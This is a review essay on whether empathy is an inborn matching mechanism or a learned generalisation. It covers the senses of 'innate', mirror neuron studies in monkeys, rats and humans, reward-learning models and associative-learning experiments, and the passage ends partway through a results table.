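# Is empathy an innate circuit or a learned generalization?

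## What empathy is, and what "innate" and "learned" can mean

Empathy, broadly, is the capacity to share, understand or care about what somebody else is feeling. Researchers study it in humans and have looked for simpler forms in rats, birds and elephants, but they disagree about where it comes from. Many assume that humans inherit a tendency to feel what others feel, and that natural selection favoured it because it made for better parents and group members. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, argues that each child acquires it through ordinary learning. Two other writers study the brain as a learning system. Beren Millidge, in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), treats care for others as a side effect of the way brains learn what is good and bad for themselves. Steven Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026),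 argues that inborn social drives act on learned concepts. Both also want to know how an artificial intelligence that learned as a brain does might come to care about people.

Part of the disagreement is about words. "Empathy" and "innate" each have several meanings, so two people who accept all the same observations can still give opposite answers.

### One burned hand

Four-year-old Nora sees Sam put his palm on a hot stove. He screams and snatches it away. Nora's stomach tightens and she begins to cry. This is emotional contagion, an automatic response in which one individual's emotion produces a similar emotion in an observer. Heyes uses "automatic" to mean that the response is quick, takes little mental effort and hardly depends on what Nora intends. She may not notice it. Something in her must link the sound of a scream, or the sight of a twisted face, to distress rather than to amusement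 or hunger. That link, whatever it consists of, is the matching mechanism. It needs explaining because what Nora sees and hears is so unlike what she feels. She knows what pain feels like, but she cannot see her own face wince.

Nora may also want Sam's hand to stop hurting. This is empathic concern, a motive to see another individual do well and not suffer, whether or not one shares the feeling. A nurse who has treated hundreds of burns can have plenty of concern without feeling any distress. And Nora may work out that Sam did not know the stove was on, or that he wants his mother more than he wants a plaster. This is mentalizing, the psychologists' term for working out what another individual thinks, wants or feels, with or without caring about it.

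In ordinary life these responses tend to occur together, which is probably why one word covers them all, but one can occur without the others. Claus Lamm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, notes in the National Academies' *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025) that empathy is associated with helping, but that sharing a feeling does not by itself lead people to help. Contagion can even make helping less likely, since the quickest way for Nora to relieve her own distress may be to leave the kitchen.

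Suppose Sam had just broken Nora's favourite toy, and his scream pleases her. This is schadenfreude, pleasure at another's misfortune. She understands that he is in pain, and his pain has caused a feeling in her, but her feeling doesn't match his and she doesn't want to end his pain. For Heyes, the match separates empathy from schadenfreude, envy and sadism. A person can also wince at someone's pain and gloat a second or two later. On Heyes's account, people appraise their own automatic response according to who the other person is and what they themselves want at that moment. What they do next may be kind or cruel, so a working matching mechanism doesn't guarantee goodwill.

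A skilled torturer is good at mentalizing but has no concern for his victim. He knows where a burn hurts most and can judge how long the victim will hold out, but the victim's pain does not bother him. Millidge makes the same point with AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly to maximise its own reward and would simulate other minds in detail without caring about them. Millidge also considers mentalizing the easiest of the three to explain. Other people's thoughts and wishes are among the best predictors of what happens next, so any sufficiently capable system that learns to predict the world should come to represent them. Whether humans also have a special inborn faculty for mentalizing is disputed, but either way, explaining how people understand others does not explain why they care about them.

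Authors use the word "empathy" for different parts of this set of components. *The emergence of human prosociality* reserves it for a feeling similar to the other person's and treats concern as a related process. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* credits rats and mice with emotional contagion but leaves open whether they have empathy, which in that paper requires something more. Heyes at one point uses evidence about concern to support her view of contagion. She cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 63 countries, which found higher scores for "Empathic Concern" in collectivist cultures. That questionnaire scale is meant to measure concern, so the result is weak evidence about how readily people catch a feeling.

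### Five senses of "innate"

In 1991 the behavioural biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings of "innate". By 2006 he and the philosopher Matteo Mameli had collected twenty-six proposed definitions, of which they thought eight had no obvious fault, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Five meanings matter most for empathy: people call a trait innate because it is there at birth, because it is heritable, because it develops reliably in nearly everyone, because it has its own place in the brain, or because natural selection shaped it for the job it does. All five are worth investigating, but people go wrong when they establish one and assume the rest.

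"Innate" can mean present at birth, but a behavior present at birth can still depend on earlier experience. Mallard ducklings prefer their mother's call to the calls of other species as soon as they hatch, even when the eggs have been kept in isolation. But ducklings begin to peep while still in the egg, and *Developmental and dynamic systems* (Grossi, Duchesne and Maney, 2026) describes how the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb tested whether that mattered. When he prevented the embryos from vocalizing, the preference disappeared. When he played a chicken's call to silenced embryos before hatching, they preferred the chicken's call after they hatched.

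Human babies also have some experience before birth. Hervais-Adelman and Townsend (2025), in *How did vocal communication come to dominate human language?*, review evidence that newborns can tell their mother's voice from a stranger's. They also describe a comparison of French and German babies two to five days old, whose cries followed the melody of the language they had heard in the womb, though Gustafson and colleagues find the evidence for such group differences unconvincing. A response in the first days of life may therefore be partly learned. Conversely, a trait can appear long after birth without being learned, as puberty does.

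Heritability is a statistic about differences. In its broad form, as *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* defines it,

H² = genetic variance ÷ total variance,

where both variances refer to one trait in one population. It measures how far genetic differences between people account for the differences in the trait. It does not measure how far genes build the trait. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* gives the example of fingers: genes matter enormously in the making of a five-fingered hand, yet much of the variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents with power tools and machines. Having one head is a still more extreme case, since everyone has one and there is no variation to divide up.

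Heyes accepts that genes contribute to individual differences in empathy, but points out that the behavioural measures in twin studies mix contagion with recognising emotions and responding deliberately to them. The relevant genes might affect how interested people are in one another, how well they read faces, or how they manage their own upset, none of which requires an inherited matching mechanism. Conversely, if every human inherited the same matching mechanism, the heritability of contagion could be close to zero.

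Reliable development is also a poor guide to whether a trait is innate. The philosopher Stephen Stich noted that everyone comes to believe that water quenches thirst, and André Ariew that everyone acquires a typical set of gut bacteria, yet few would call either innate. Likewise, every child gets hurt and hears crying while hurt, so a link between pain and crying could be both universal and learned.

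A skill can have a dedicated brain region without being innate, though many people find such a region the most persuasive sign of innateness. Literate adults have a small region, the visual word form area, that responds specially to strings of letters. Evolution cannot have built it for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old, as Ventura (2014) notes in *Let's face it*. To follow what happens in the visual cortex as children learn to read, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, before and during their first year at school. The region is in much the same place from person to person, which *The reading brain* attributes to connections that already run between areas for vision, sound and meaning. So genes may well explain where the region is, while schooling explains what it does.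 Heyes likewise expects the matching mechanism to depend on particular cortical circuits tuned by experience.

That leaves selection. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (Shea, 2012) argues that many human adaptations, such as making tools or cooperating in a hunt, depend heavily on learning and culture. Selection acts on the finished ability, however a child acquires it. A useful trait may also not have originated as an adaptation. In Millidge's view, care for others began as a by-product, and evolution later strengthened it in some settings and weakened it in others.

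One way to avoid this confusion is to use "innate" in only one sense. Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses it to mean "unlearned", where learning is any process that extracts information from input according to a set of rules. Shea objects that no definition of learning makes this work, because a narrow one counts too many variable traits as innate and a wide one counts many universal, stable traits, such as the ducklings' preference, as learned. This is a good objection to calling whole traits innate. It has less force if we ask, for each component of a trait, what the genes specify without help from experience and what experience then adds. Carruthers sees the open question in roughly these terms. Everyone accepts that some machinery is unlearned, since nobody can learn how to learn from nothing, and the disagreement is about how much there is and how specialised it is.

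He also warns against equating "innate" with "unalterable". Infants dislike bitter tastes without being taught to, and adults come to enjoy them. Evidence that training can strengthen or reverse someone's empathy therefore does not prove that training produced it.

### Brain regions and reward learning

Much of the evidence concerns a few parts of the brain. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere towards the front, and the anterior insula, a patch of cortex folded in behind the temples, are active both when people are in pain and when they watch others in pain. The scans that show this measure blood flow, so they cannot show how a region processes pain. The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, helps to attach fear and other bodily reactions to the situations that predict them. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, takes part in planning and decision-making.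 The hypothalamus and the brainstem lie below all of these and control hunger, body temperature, reflexes and much else. Byrnes places the brain's genetically specified drives in these two structures and counts the cortex and the amygdala among the parts that learn, although people often speak of the amygdala as if it were purely instinctive.

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from reward and punishment. Three of its terms are indispensable here. The reward function is the rule that issues the actual reward signals; in Nora it includes whatever makes a burn hurt. The learned value model is her learned prediction of how rewarding a situation will be. (Millidge's "learnt reward model" is close to this.) The prediction error is the gap between what happened and what the model predicted. In the simplest version, with reward r, predicted value V and a learning rate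 α between 0 and 1,

prediction error = r − V, and new V = old V + α × (prediction error).

Say a burn is worth −10 and α is 0.5. Before she knows about stoves, Nora gives a glowing hotplate a value of 0. Her first burn produces an error of −10 and moves the value to −5. A second burn produces an error of −5 and moves it to −7.5. Soon she finds the sight of the hotplate unpleasant, even when it isn't burning her. In this vocabulary, an innate drive is a genetically specified circuit that produces reward or punishment signals under certain conditions. Nora's dislike of Sam's pain could therefore come from her reward function, which might contain a rule that responds to other people's suffering, or from her value model, which might have generalized from burns on her own hand to burns on his.

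### Four candidate answers

Two of the four main answers to where empathy comes from are competing explanations of contagion, and the other two are mainly about concern. Someone can consistently accept one answer from each pair.

The traditional proposal is an inherited matching mechanism, and its best-known defenders are Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal. On their view, mammals evolved a tendency to become distressed when others are distressed because it made them attentive parents and alerted them to danger that others had noticed. This explains why Nora cries when Sam does, but explaining her wish to help requires an extra step from shared distress to care. If the proposal is right, an animal should be able to catch the distress of another member of its species without first learning what the signs of distress mean. If animals catch fear or pain only after they have been through something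 similar themselves, that would count against the proposal. A defender can reply that experience only switches on or calibrates an inherited link, so the details of the experience matter.

Heyes's learned matching hypothesis explains the same component by ordinary association. Nora has often heard crying while she was distressed herself, and the two have become linked. A matching response in an infant with no opportunity to form the association would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. So would a built-in bias that made people link another's pain with their own distress far more easily than with their own pleasure, because genes would then be favouring the match. Heyes reports finding no evidence of such a bias. Her hypothesis doesn't explain why Nora would fetch cold water, but association might play a part in that too. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial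 Behavior* proposes that people learn to value others' happiness when it regularly predicts rewards of their own.

In spillover, value learned from one's own experiences extends to similar experiences of others. If Nora's brain represents "my hand is burning" and "Sam's hand is burning" in overlapping ways, a value model trained on the first will also give the second a bad score, and she will want it to stop. Millidge explains concern this way and extends a version of the explanation to contagion. On this account, concern should grow with the similarity between observer and sufferer. But if the sight of Sam's burn has a value of −4 for Nora and then nothing happens to her, then by the arithmetic above the prediction error is 0 − (−4) = +4, which pushes the value back towards zero. Concern that stays strong through years of such corrections would suggest that something else maintains it. Byrnes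 adds in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily attach different feelings to things that are alike in some respects, such as tofu and feta.

Byrnes proposes that concern for others comes from an innate drive that acts on learned concepts. The same circuit would also account for schadenfreude, because it makes the pleasure of people we like rewarding and the pleasure of people we hate unpleasant. His account has to explain how an inborn circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem reacts to the right concepts. The genome cannot contain the concept of Sam, or of a stove, and the cortex learns those concepts from scratch, in unlabeled patterns. Byrnes suggests that the learning starts from crude inborn detectors for things such as faces and voices. He is confident of this but describes the particular social circuits as speculative. The idea would be weakened if a thorough search of the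 hypothalamus and brainstem found no such circuit, or if a learning agent with a purely selfish reward function still developed lasting concern for others.

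## Mirror neurons and shared responses to pain

Mirror neurons are probably the best-known evidence that empathy is innate. A mirror neuron responds both when an animal does or feels something and when it observes another doing or feeling the same. If Nora has cells that fire when she burns her hand and also when she sees Sam burn his, those cells look very much like a mechanism for matching his pain to her own, though their firing alone doesn't show that she was born with them.

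### Discovery in monkeys

Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues discovered mirror neurons by chance while studying how macaques grasp objects, as Rajmohan and Mohandas recount in *Mirror neuron system* (2007). They were recording from single neurons in F5, part of the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Some neurons that fired when a monkey grasped something also fired when the monkey watched someone else grasp it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the first report to 1992 and the name "mirror neurons" to 1996.

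Mirror neurons made up 17% of the F5 cells sampled in the most detailed early study, which the neuroscientist Gregory Hickok summarises in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009). Roughly half of them responded to only one type of action, most often grasping. They did not respond to food or a face on its own, or to a hand miming a grasp with no object there, though later recordings found weaker responses to movements without an object.

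Two further experiments suggested that the cells respond to more than the sight of a movement. When a screen hid the end of a grasp, and the monkey knew an object was behind the screen, more than half of the neurons tested still fired. When monkeys heard a noisy action they could not see, such as someone breaking a peanut, about 15% of the neurons fired.

### The argument from actions to emotions

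In *A unifying view of the basis of social cognition* (2004), Gallese, Keysers and Rizzolatti used these findings to build a theory of how people understand one another.

1. Monkeys have motor neurons that fire both when they perform an action and when they see it.
2. The firing tracks what the action is, since many of the neurons respond when the monkey cannot see the end of it or can only hear it.
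3. Watching an action engages the human motor system too. When someone watches a hand gesture, for instance, the muscles that would make the same gesture respond more strongly to a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex.
4. Emotions follow the same pattern. The anterior insula is active both when people are disgusted and when they see someone else's disgusted face.
5. People therefore understand what others do and feel, in the most basic way, by activating the machinery with which they do and feel the same things themselves. Gallese and colleagues call this "simulation".

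Most of the evidence on emotions came from studies of disgust. In one brain-scanning experiment, the same part of the anterior insula became active when people smelled disgusting odours and when they watched films of others sniffing a glass and grimacing. Patient NK, who had damage to the left insula and nearby structures, could recognise other emotions but not disgust, either in a face or in the sound of retching. He also reported feeling less disgust himself. Patient B, whose insula was damaged on both sides, watched an experimenter retch and spit out food, and said the food was "delicious". Gallese and colleagues thought pain probably worked in a similar way. They accepted that people can also work out an emotion by thinking about what they see, but held that this gives only "a pale, detached account" of it. They did not address how observers know whose feeling it is.

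In this argument, the evidence about monkeys' actions comes from recordings of single cells, but the evidence about human emotions comes mostly from scans and injuries, which concern whole regions. A region can be active in two situations even if none of its cells is active in both. Nor does activity in a brain area while people watch an emotion establish by itself that they understand the emotion through that activity.

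Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal had already proposed a broader theory in 2002, the perception-action model. According to the model, when Nora attends to Sam's pain, her own representations of that state automatically become active and trigger the associated bodily responses unless something inhibits them. The model covers many species and does not depend on any particular type of cell. It also includes a role for experience, since Preston and de Waal expect the response to be stronger when the observer has been through something similar or knows the sufferer well.

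### Do mirror neurons explain understanding?

Hickok studies speech. According to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), he had begun opening his talks by saying that his work had nothing to do with mirror neurons, and in 2009 a journal editor invited him to write a critique. His central argument is that if people use the same mechanism to produce and understand an action, damage to that mechanism should impair both abilities.

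Researchers had disrupted F5 in monkeys and impaired their grasping, but had never reported that the monkeys then failed to recognise grasping. Rizzolatti and Laila Craighero considered it unfeasible to test whether disrupting mirror neurons impairs recognition, because these neurons are found in both hemispheres and in the parietal cortex, and because the brain has other ways of recognising actions. Hickok replied that if understanding really depends on the motor system, any disruption large enough to impair grasping should impair understanding to the same degree.

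Studies of people with brain damage give mixed evidence on whether recognising an action depends on being able to perform it. Among 37 patients with damage to one hemisphere, those who were worse at using objects also tended to be worse at recognising mimed actions (r = 0.58). But one patient in another group used objects perfectly and recognised only 20% of actions, and seven of 21 patients with limb apraxia, which makes skilled movements difficult, had no trouble recognising gestures. These exceptions are stronger evidence than the correlation, because a single injury can easily damage two separate abilities at once. Most people can also recognise saxophone playing and barking without being able to do either.

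Hickok prefers a more modest explanation. Other cells in F5 fire at the sight of a graspable object, and researchers assume that this helps prepare the hand, not that the cells understand the object. Mirror neurons may likewise link a seen action to an associated movement, while understanding happens elsewhere. Hickok suggests the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the temporal lobe where cells respond to a wide range of observed movements. On this view, the neurons that fire at the sound of a breaking peanut show only that the monkey has come to associate the noise with the action.

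Rizzolatti and Corrado Sinigaglia revised the theory in 2010. They argued that someone who has never touched a saxophone can label what a player is doing, but only a person with the motor skill understands it "from the inside". This deals with Hickok's examples but makes the theory harder to test, because the experimenter now needs a measure of inside understanding other than motor activity. *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model* (2026) describes a similar problem in that the original proposal never defined "understanding" independently, so researchers testing it measured recognition, discrimination or prediction. After three decades there is no causal evidence about what the different types of cell do.

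The two camps still disagreed in 2022. Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues, in *Mirror neurons 30 years later*, held that in several species the brain maps others' actions, emotions and sensations onto the systems it uses for the animal's own. Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur, in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, concluded that brain areas containing mirror neurons help with low-level processing, such as distinguishing types of grip, but not with inferring intentions.

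Recent recordings are consistent with a modest role for mirror neurons. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, recorded 433 premotor neurons in macaques that performed four kinds of grasp and watched a person perform them. Of the 240 mirror neurons with enough data, only 67 had a similar ranking of the four grasps in both situations. However, a decoder, a program that reads information out of neural activity, could be trained on the population's activity while the monkey watched and then identify the grasp the monkey was making. The reverse also worked, and the success depended on those 67 cells. Co-author Vassilis Raos told Eric Dolan that the results do not establish a causal role in understanding others, although Dolan's 2026 report on the study is headlined *Scientists just settled a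 decades-old debate about the brain's mirror neurons*. An earlier study of other premotor areas, by Albertini, Lanzilotto and colleagues (2021), *Largely shared neural codes for biological and nonbiological observed movements*, is even less favourable to such a role. The monkeys' neurons had much the same code for observed movements whether or not a living thing made them, and a different code for the monkeys' own actions.

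Evidence from single human neurons is scarce. In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes in the brains of two people with paralysed limbs while they watched hand actions or intended to make them. In each of three motor cortex implants, between 7 and 18 recorded units responded in both situations. In the parietal cortex, further back, 76 units did so in one participant and 61 in the other. When the instructed action differed from the one on the screen, the parietal cells represented the seen action only if it mattered for the task, which is hard to reconcile with automatic mirroring.

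All this weakens the claim that mirror neurons let people understand one another. It weakens the idea that they produce emotional contagion much less, because contagion requires no understanding. Nora's stomach can tighten if the sight of Sam's burn merely sets off some of the activity that her own pain would. The simple association that Hickok proposes for F5 would be enough, provided that it links the sight of another person's pain to that activity. So the case for contagion has to rest on cells that respond to emotions.

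### Rats that watch other rats

Some of the best evidence comes from Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*. They put electrodes into the anterior cingulate cortex of 17 rats and compared three situations, in which the rat watched another rat receive foot shocks, felt a painfully hot laser on its own paw or tail, or heard a tone it had learned to associate with shocks. The tone frightens a rat without hurting it, so it helps distinguish pain from fear. As controls, the team delivered the shock to a grid beside the other rat and aimed the laser close to the observer's body but not at it.

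The team isolated 84 cells in 13 of the rats and followed them through every session. Of these, 59 fired more when the other rat got a shock than when the grid did. Of those 59, 28 also responded to the rat's own pain from the laser and 14 responded to the tone, but only 3 responded to both. So 39 of the 59, about two thirds, had some kind of mirror property, and 25 of those responded to the rat's own pain but not to the tone. Each test had a false-positive rate of 5%, so chance alone would produce about three such cells. The cells weren't simply responding to squeaks, because rats squeaked when they got a strong shock but not when the laser hit them.

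A cell that responds in two situations may still carry different information in each. It could fire more as another's pain gets worse and less as its owner's does. Carrillo and colleagues therefore looked for a common code, meaning that one rule reads the intensity of pain from the neurons no matter who is suffering. They used a decoder of the form

estimated intensity = b + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₆₉n₆₉,

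where n₁ to n₆₉ are the numbers of spikes from the 69 neurons with enough data, and b and the weights w are constants. They chose the constants to fit trials on which the rats watched strong shocks, weak shocks or none. Then, without adjusting them, they fed in the spikes recorded during the laser trials. The estimates correlated with the real intensity of the laser at r = 0.66. The decoder rated a laser just below the pain threshold much the same as one that missed the rat, so it was probably picking up pain and not mere warmth or the click of the button.

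The transfer failed in the other direction. When the team trained the decoder on the rats' own pain from the laser, its estimates of the other rat's shocks were no better than chance (r = 0.13). This kind of decoder uses as few cells as it can. It used seven when trained on witnessed shocks, and those cells also carried information about first-hand pain. It used four when trained on the laser, and those carried no information about the other rat. So the neurons that best show how badly another rat is hurt also show how badly the observer is hurt, but the reverse does not always hold. The watching rat seems to reproduce only part of the pattern that goes with being hurt. Transfer did work both ways among 11 cells that responded to both the laser and witnessed shocks, but this is less impressive because the team had picked the cells for that reason.

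These recordings don't show whether the activity affects what a rat does, so Carrillo and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the same region in six new rats and gave eight others salt water. The drugged rats froze, a sign of fear, much less than the others while they watched another rat being shocked, but just as much when they heard the tone. The region therefore contributes to contagion rather than to freezing in general. However, the drug silenced all the cells around the injection, not just mirror neurons, so other cells may have produced the effect. The drugged rats also still froze more during the shocks than beforehand, so the contagion had not disappeared.

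It is also unclear how specific the cells are to pain. A burn is happening now, while a tone warns of something to come, and the cells may respond to that difference or to how strongly each event arouses the rat. The team also recorded the responses to the tone a day later, when some cells might have drifted away from the electrodes. Carrillo and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also distinguish contagion from empathy, which would require the observer to understand that the pain belongs to someone else.

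### People who watch others in pain

Most of the evidence in humans comes from brain scans. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* describes a 2004 experiment by Tania Singer and colleagues, in which the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex were active both when participants were in pain and when they imagined a loved one's pain. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* explains that participants did not have to see the other person suffer, because a signal told them that the person was getting a painful stimulus. The somatosensory cortices, which register where and how strongly something touches the body, responded only to the participants' own pain. This suggested that Nora could share how unpleasant Sam's burn is without feeling it in her palm, although a later experiment with magnetic stimulation found some involvement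 of the bodily side of pain as well.

Studies disagree about exactly where the overlap lies. Singer's group found that the dorsal, or upper, part of the anterior cingulate was active only for first-hand pain, but Morrison and colleagues, using pinpricks, found that the right dorsal part was active for other people's pain too. Regions that respond to both usually don't respond equally. In *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025), the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex responded more strongly to people's own pain than to another person's.

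A more basic difficulty is that each point in a scan pools the activity of an enormous number of neurons, so two responses can seem to overlap even when they involve different cells. In the related case of social and physical pain, scans had suggested shared brain regions, but *Social Exclusion Amplifies Behavioral Responses to Physical Pain via Insular Neuromodulation* (2025) found no overlap between the responses to the two in individual cells of the rodent insula.

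Decoders can extract more information from a brain scan than a map of active regions provides, but they have given mixed results in humans. Carrillo and colleagues cite work in which a decoder trained to detect whether another person was in pain could also detect whether the participant was. In other work, a decoder trained to estimate how much pain another person was in could not do the same for the participant's own pain. The failure is more informative because the anterior cingulate responds to many striking events besides pain, so a yes-or-no decoder might succeed by detecting that something important has happened. Carrillo and colleagues suspect that the scans blur together cells that respond to different things. They tested this in their rats by pooling the activity within about 0.2 millimetres of each electrode. Selectivity appeared to fall, but the difference was not statistically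 significant (p = 0.054).

A sham painkiller can reduce people's pain if they believe it works. If it also changes how they respond to the pain of others, the two responses probably depend on some of the same processes. Carrillo and colleagues report that both placebos and real painkillers alter empathy for pain. This is better evidence of a functional link than overlapping brain scans, because the experiments change something and observe the result, but it does not identify the link. Someone who has taken a pill and expects pain to be mild may be calmer about pain in general, and may also judge other people's pain to be milder, even if no single set of cells represents both their own pain and that of others.

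The most direct human evidence comes from people with epilepsy whose doctors have placed electrodes inside their skulls to prepare for surgery. An early study of this kind found pain-related activity in the anterior cingulate both when patients received a painful stimulus and when they saw someone else receive it. This is very little evidence for a general claim, since Carrillo and colleagues count only one human neuron that responded in both cases.

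Later teams recorded from many more brain sites, but only while patients watched others in pain. In *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity*, Soyman, Bruls and colleagues (2022) showed seven patients short films of a woman whose face reacted to electric shocks or whose hand was hit with a belt. At 27 of 85 recording sites in the insula, activity rose with how much pain the patient thought the woman was in. Some sites responded this way only to the faces, some only to the hands, and some to both. In *Intracranial EEG signals disentangle multi-areal neural dynamics of vicarious pain perception*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) showed 22 patients pictures of injured and uninjured hands. Activity differed between the two after about 60 milliseconds in the inferior frontal gyrus, 120 in the anterior insula, 180 in the anterior cingulate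 and 370 in the amygdala. These recordings show that insula activity tracks how much another person seems to suffer and that several regions respond quickly. Because the patients were not hurt themselves, the recordings cannot show that the same cells respond to first-hand pain, let alone encode it in the same way. The case for shared cells is therefore much stronger in rats than in people.

### How a shared code could arise

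If someone repeated the rat experiment in humans and got the same result, we would know a good deal about how contagion works in a mature brain. We would know that seeing or hearing another person in pain activates some of the cells involved in the observer's own pain, and that those cells help produce the observer's distress.

We would still not know where the connections came from, because Nora should have such cells whether she inherited a matching mechanism or acquired it by association. Carrillo and colleagues lean towards learning for their own rats, all of which had received shocks some weeks before the recordings. They suggest that a rat hears itself squeak while it is in pain, so another rat's squeak can later activate the same cells. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar dispute about mirror neurons for actions, where researchers now disagree about whether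 genes guide the learning. *Learning to understand others' actions* points out that mirror neurons could develop through association and still help with understanding, so a learned origin does not imply an unimportant function.

A shared code does not explain concern for others either. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that sharing another rat's pain prepares the observer for the same danger, which benefits the observer. They propose silencing the mirror neurons to see whether a rat becomes less willing to help. To find out whether a rat or a person needs experience to acquire mirror neurons, researchers have to control the observer's past experience, because an ordinary adult has already felt pain and heard its own cries many times.

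## Emotional contagion as learned association

Heyes proposes that those connections come from associative learning, which researchers have documented in every major group of animals. When two events repeatedly occur close together and one predicts the other, an animal comes to respond to the first as if the second were coming. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell because the bell had regularly come before food. According to Heyes's learned matching hypothesis, people learn to wince at another person's wince in much the same way.

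### Where a child could learn to match

Heyes describes the matching mechanism as a set of separate links, each joining a visible or audible sign of an emotion to a bodily response that belongs to the same emotion. At first, the brain areas involved in feeling distress respond only to a child's own troubles. As these areas become linked to those that process faces and voices, they start to respond to other people's troubles too.

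The simplest source of links between cues and feelings is self-stimulation. The newborn Nora hears herself cry while she is distressed, so she can learn on her own to associate the sound with distress. Four years later, Sam's scream is similar enough to her own to bring back some of that distress. She can also learn a link for a clenched fist, since she can see her own hands.

Nora cannot see her own face, so she needs other people to learn which facial expressions go with which feelings. One way she can learn this is through synchronous emotion, when two people react to the same event in the same way at the same time. Thunder frightens both Nora and Sam, and each sees a frightened face while feeling frightened. Heyes gives the example of a football crowd, where a disappointed fan sees other fans wince. The other way is through affect mirroring, when a caregiver imitates a baby's expression.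 Nora frowns, her father frowns back, and she sees a frown while she still has the feeling that made her frown.

According to studies from the 1970s and 1980s that Heyes cites, Western infants spend about 65% of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. During this time, one partner's behaviour matches the other's about once a minute, and 79% of these matches occur because the caregiver imitates the infant. A baby who is awake for ten hours would therefore see roughly 300 imitations a day. This estimate combines separate studies, and not every imitation involves an emotion. But mothers copy emotional expressions more than other facial movements, such as twitches, and they copy anger and sadness as well as happiness. Accurate copying matters for the hypothesis because a mother who met every sad face with a smile would teach her baby to associate sadness with smiles.

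If Heyes is right, contagion through sound should be easier to acquire than contagion through sight, because an animal can hear its own cries but usually needs others to mirror its facial expressions. She points out that many of the known examples in animals depend on calls. The hypothesis also explains why dogs catch emotions from humans, since both are startled by the same loud noises and pleased by the same visitors. Children of depressed mothers receive less mirroring and show less empathy, as the hypothesis predicts, but the genes and homes they share with their mothers could also explain this. Rodents catch fear more readily from familiar animals, which Preston and de Waal take as a sign of an adaptation for life among relatives and allies. Heyes replies that a rat's cage-mates are the animals it has most often been frightened alongside. Both theories predict the result, so it doesn't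 favour either.

### The arithmetic of a match

A standard rule for how an association grows is

V ← V + α(λ − V).

This rule has the same form as the one for Nora and the hotplate, but V is now the strength of a link between two events, and λ is the strength that V approaches if the pairings continue. If V is the strength of the link from the sound of crying to distress, λ is 1, and the learning rate α is 0.2, the first pairing raises V from 0 to 0.2. The second adds 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, which raises V to 0.36, and the third raises it to about 0.49. After n pairings, V = 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so V is about 0.97 after sixteen.

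Nobody knows the value of α for a baby, but it hardly matters when pairings are so frequent. Even if α were only 0.001, a link with 300 pairings a day would reach 0.97 in twelve days.

The rule can link mismatched emotions as easily as matching ones. Suppose Nora has a brother who torments her, and whenever he gets hurt she enjoys an hour of peace. With the same α, sixteen such occasions strengthen the link between his crying and her pleasure from 0 to 0.97. If his crying also no longer coincides with any distress of her own, λ for the old link between his crying and her distress is now 0, and the same sixteen occasions weaken that link from 0.97 to about 0.03. Nora would then enjoy the sound of her brother crying. On Heyes's account, most children learn matching responses instead because their own bodies and the people around them provide far more matching pairings in ordinary life.

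### Training people to mirror the wrong movement

The most thorough tests of this idea involve hand movements. In *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) tried to reverse people's mirror responses. They measured how strongly muscles in the index and little fingers responded to a magnetic pulse. Each finger's response is normally stronger when a person watches the same finger move on someone else's hand. The team tested 44 people and chose the 16 who showed this pattern most clearly. Half then practised copying the finger movements they saw on a screen, while the other half practised moving the index finger when they saw a little finger move, and vice versa. Each person did 864 trials.

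A day later, the people who had copied showed the same pattern as before. In the other group the pattern had reversed, and seeing the index finger move now favoured the little-finger muscle. Both groups had seen and made the same movements equally often, and only the pairing differed. Both were picked for unusually strong responses, which can drift back towards the average on a second test. Drift probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the copying group's scores held up and drift would weaken the pattern, not reverse it. The main limitation is that each group had only eight people.

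In *Mirror neurons*, Cook, Bird and colleagues used such training as part of a broader argument that mirror neurons come from ordinary associative learning and need not have evolved for any particular purpose. They also argued that infants get enough experience to learn the links, and that association explains the full range of the cells' properties. For example, some of the monkeys' cells respond to the sound of ripping paper, and Catmur and colleagues point out that evolution could not have specified that sound in advance. Association can also explain why some mirror neurons respond only to a particular hand or grip while others respond to grasping in general. According to *Where do mirror neurons come from?*, the difference depends on whether experience has paired the fine details of seen and performed actions or only their broad type.

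A larger experiment suggests that the effects of such training are more limited. In *Does experience modulate automatic imitation?*, Genovese, Fanghella and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency to move faster when someone else is making the same movement. Eighty people bent or straightened their fingers according to a coloured cue, while a hand on the screen did one or the other. They were slower when the hand did the opposite, and the size of this delay measures how strongly they tended to imitate. Forty of them then did the opposite of what they saw for 720 trials, and repeated the original test the next day.

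| Time from seen movement to cue | Slowing before training | Slowing after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 23 ms | 21 ms |
| 100 ms | 47 ms | 31 ms |
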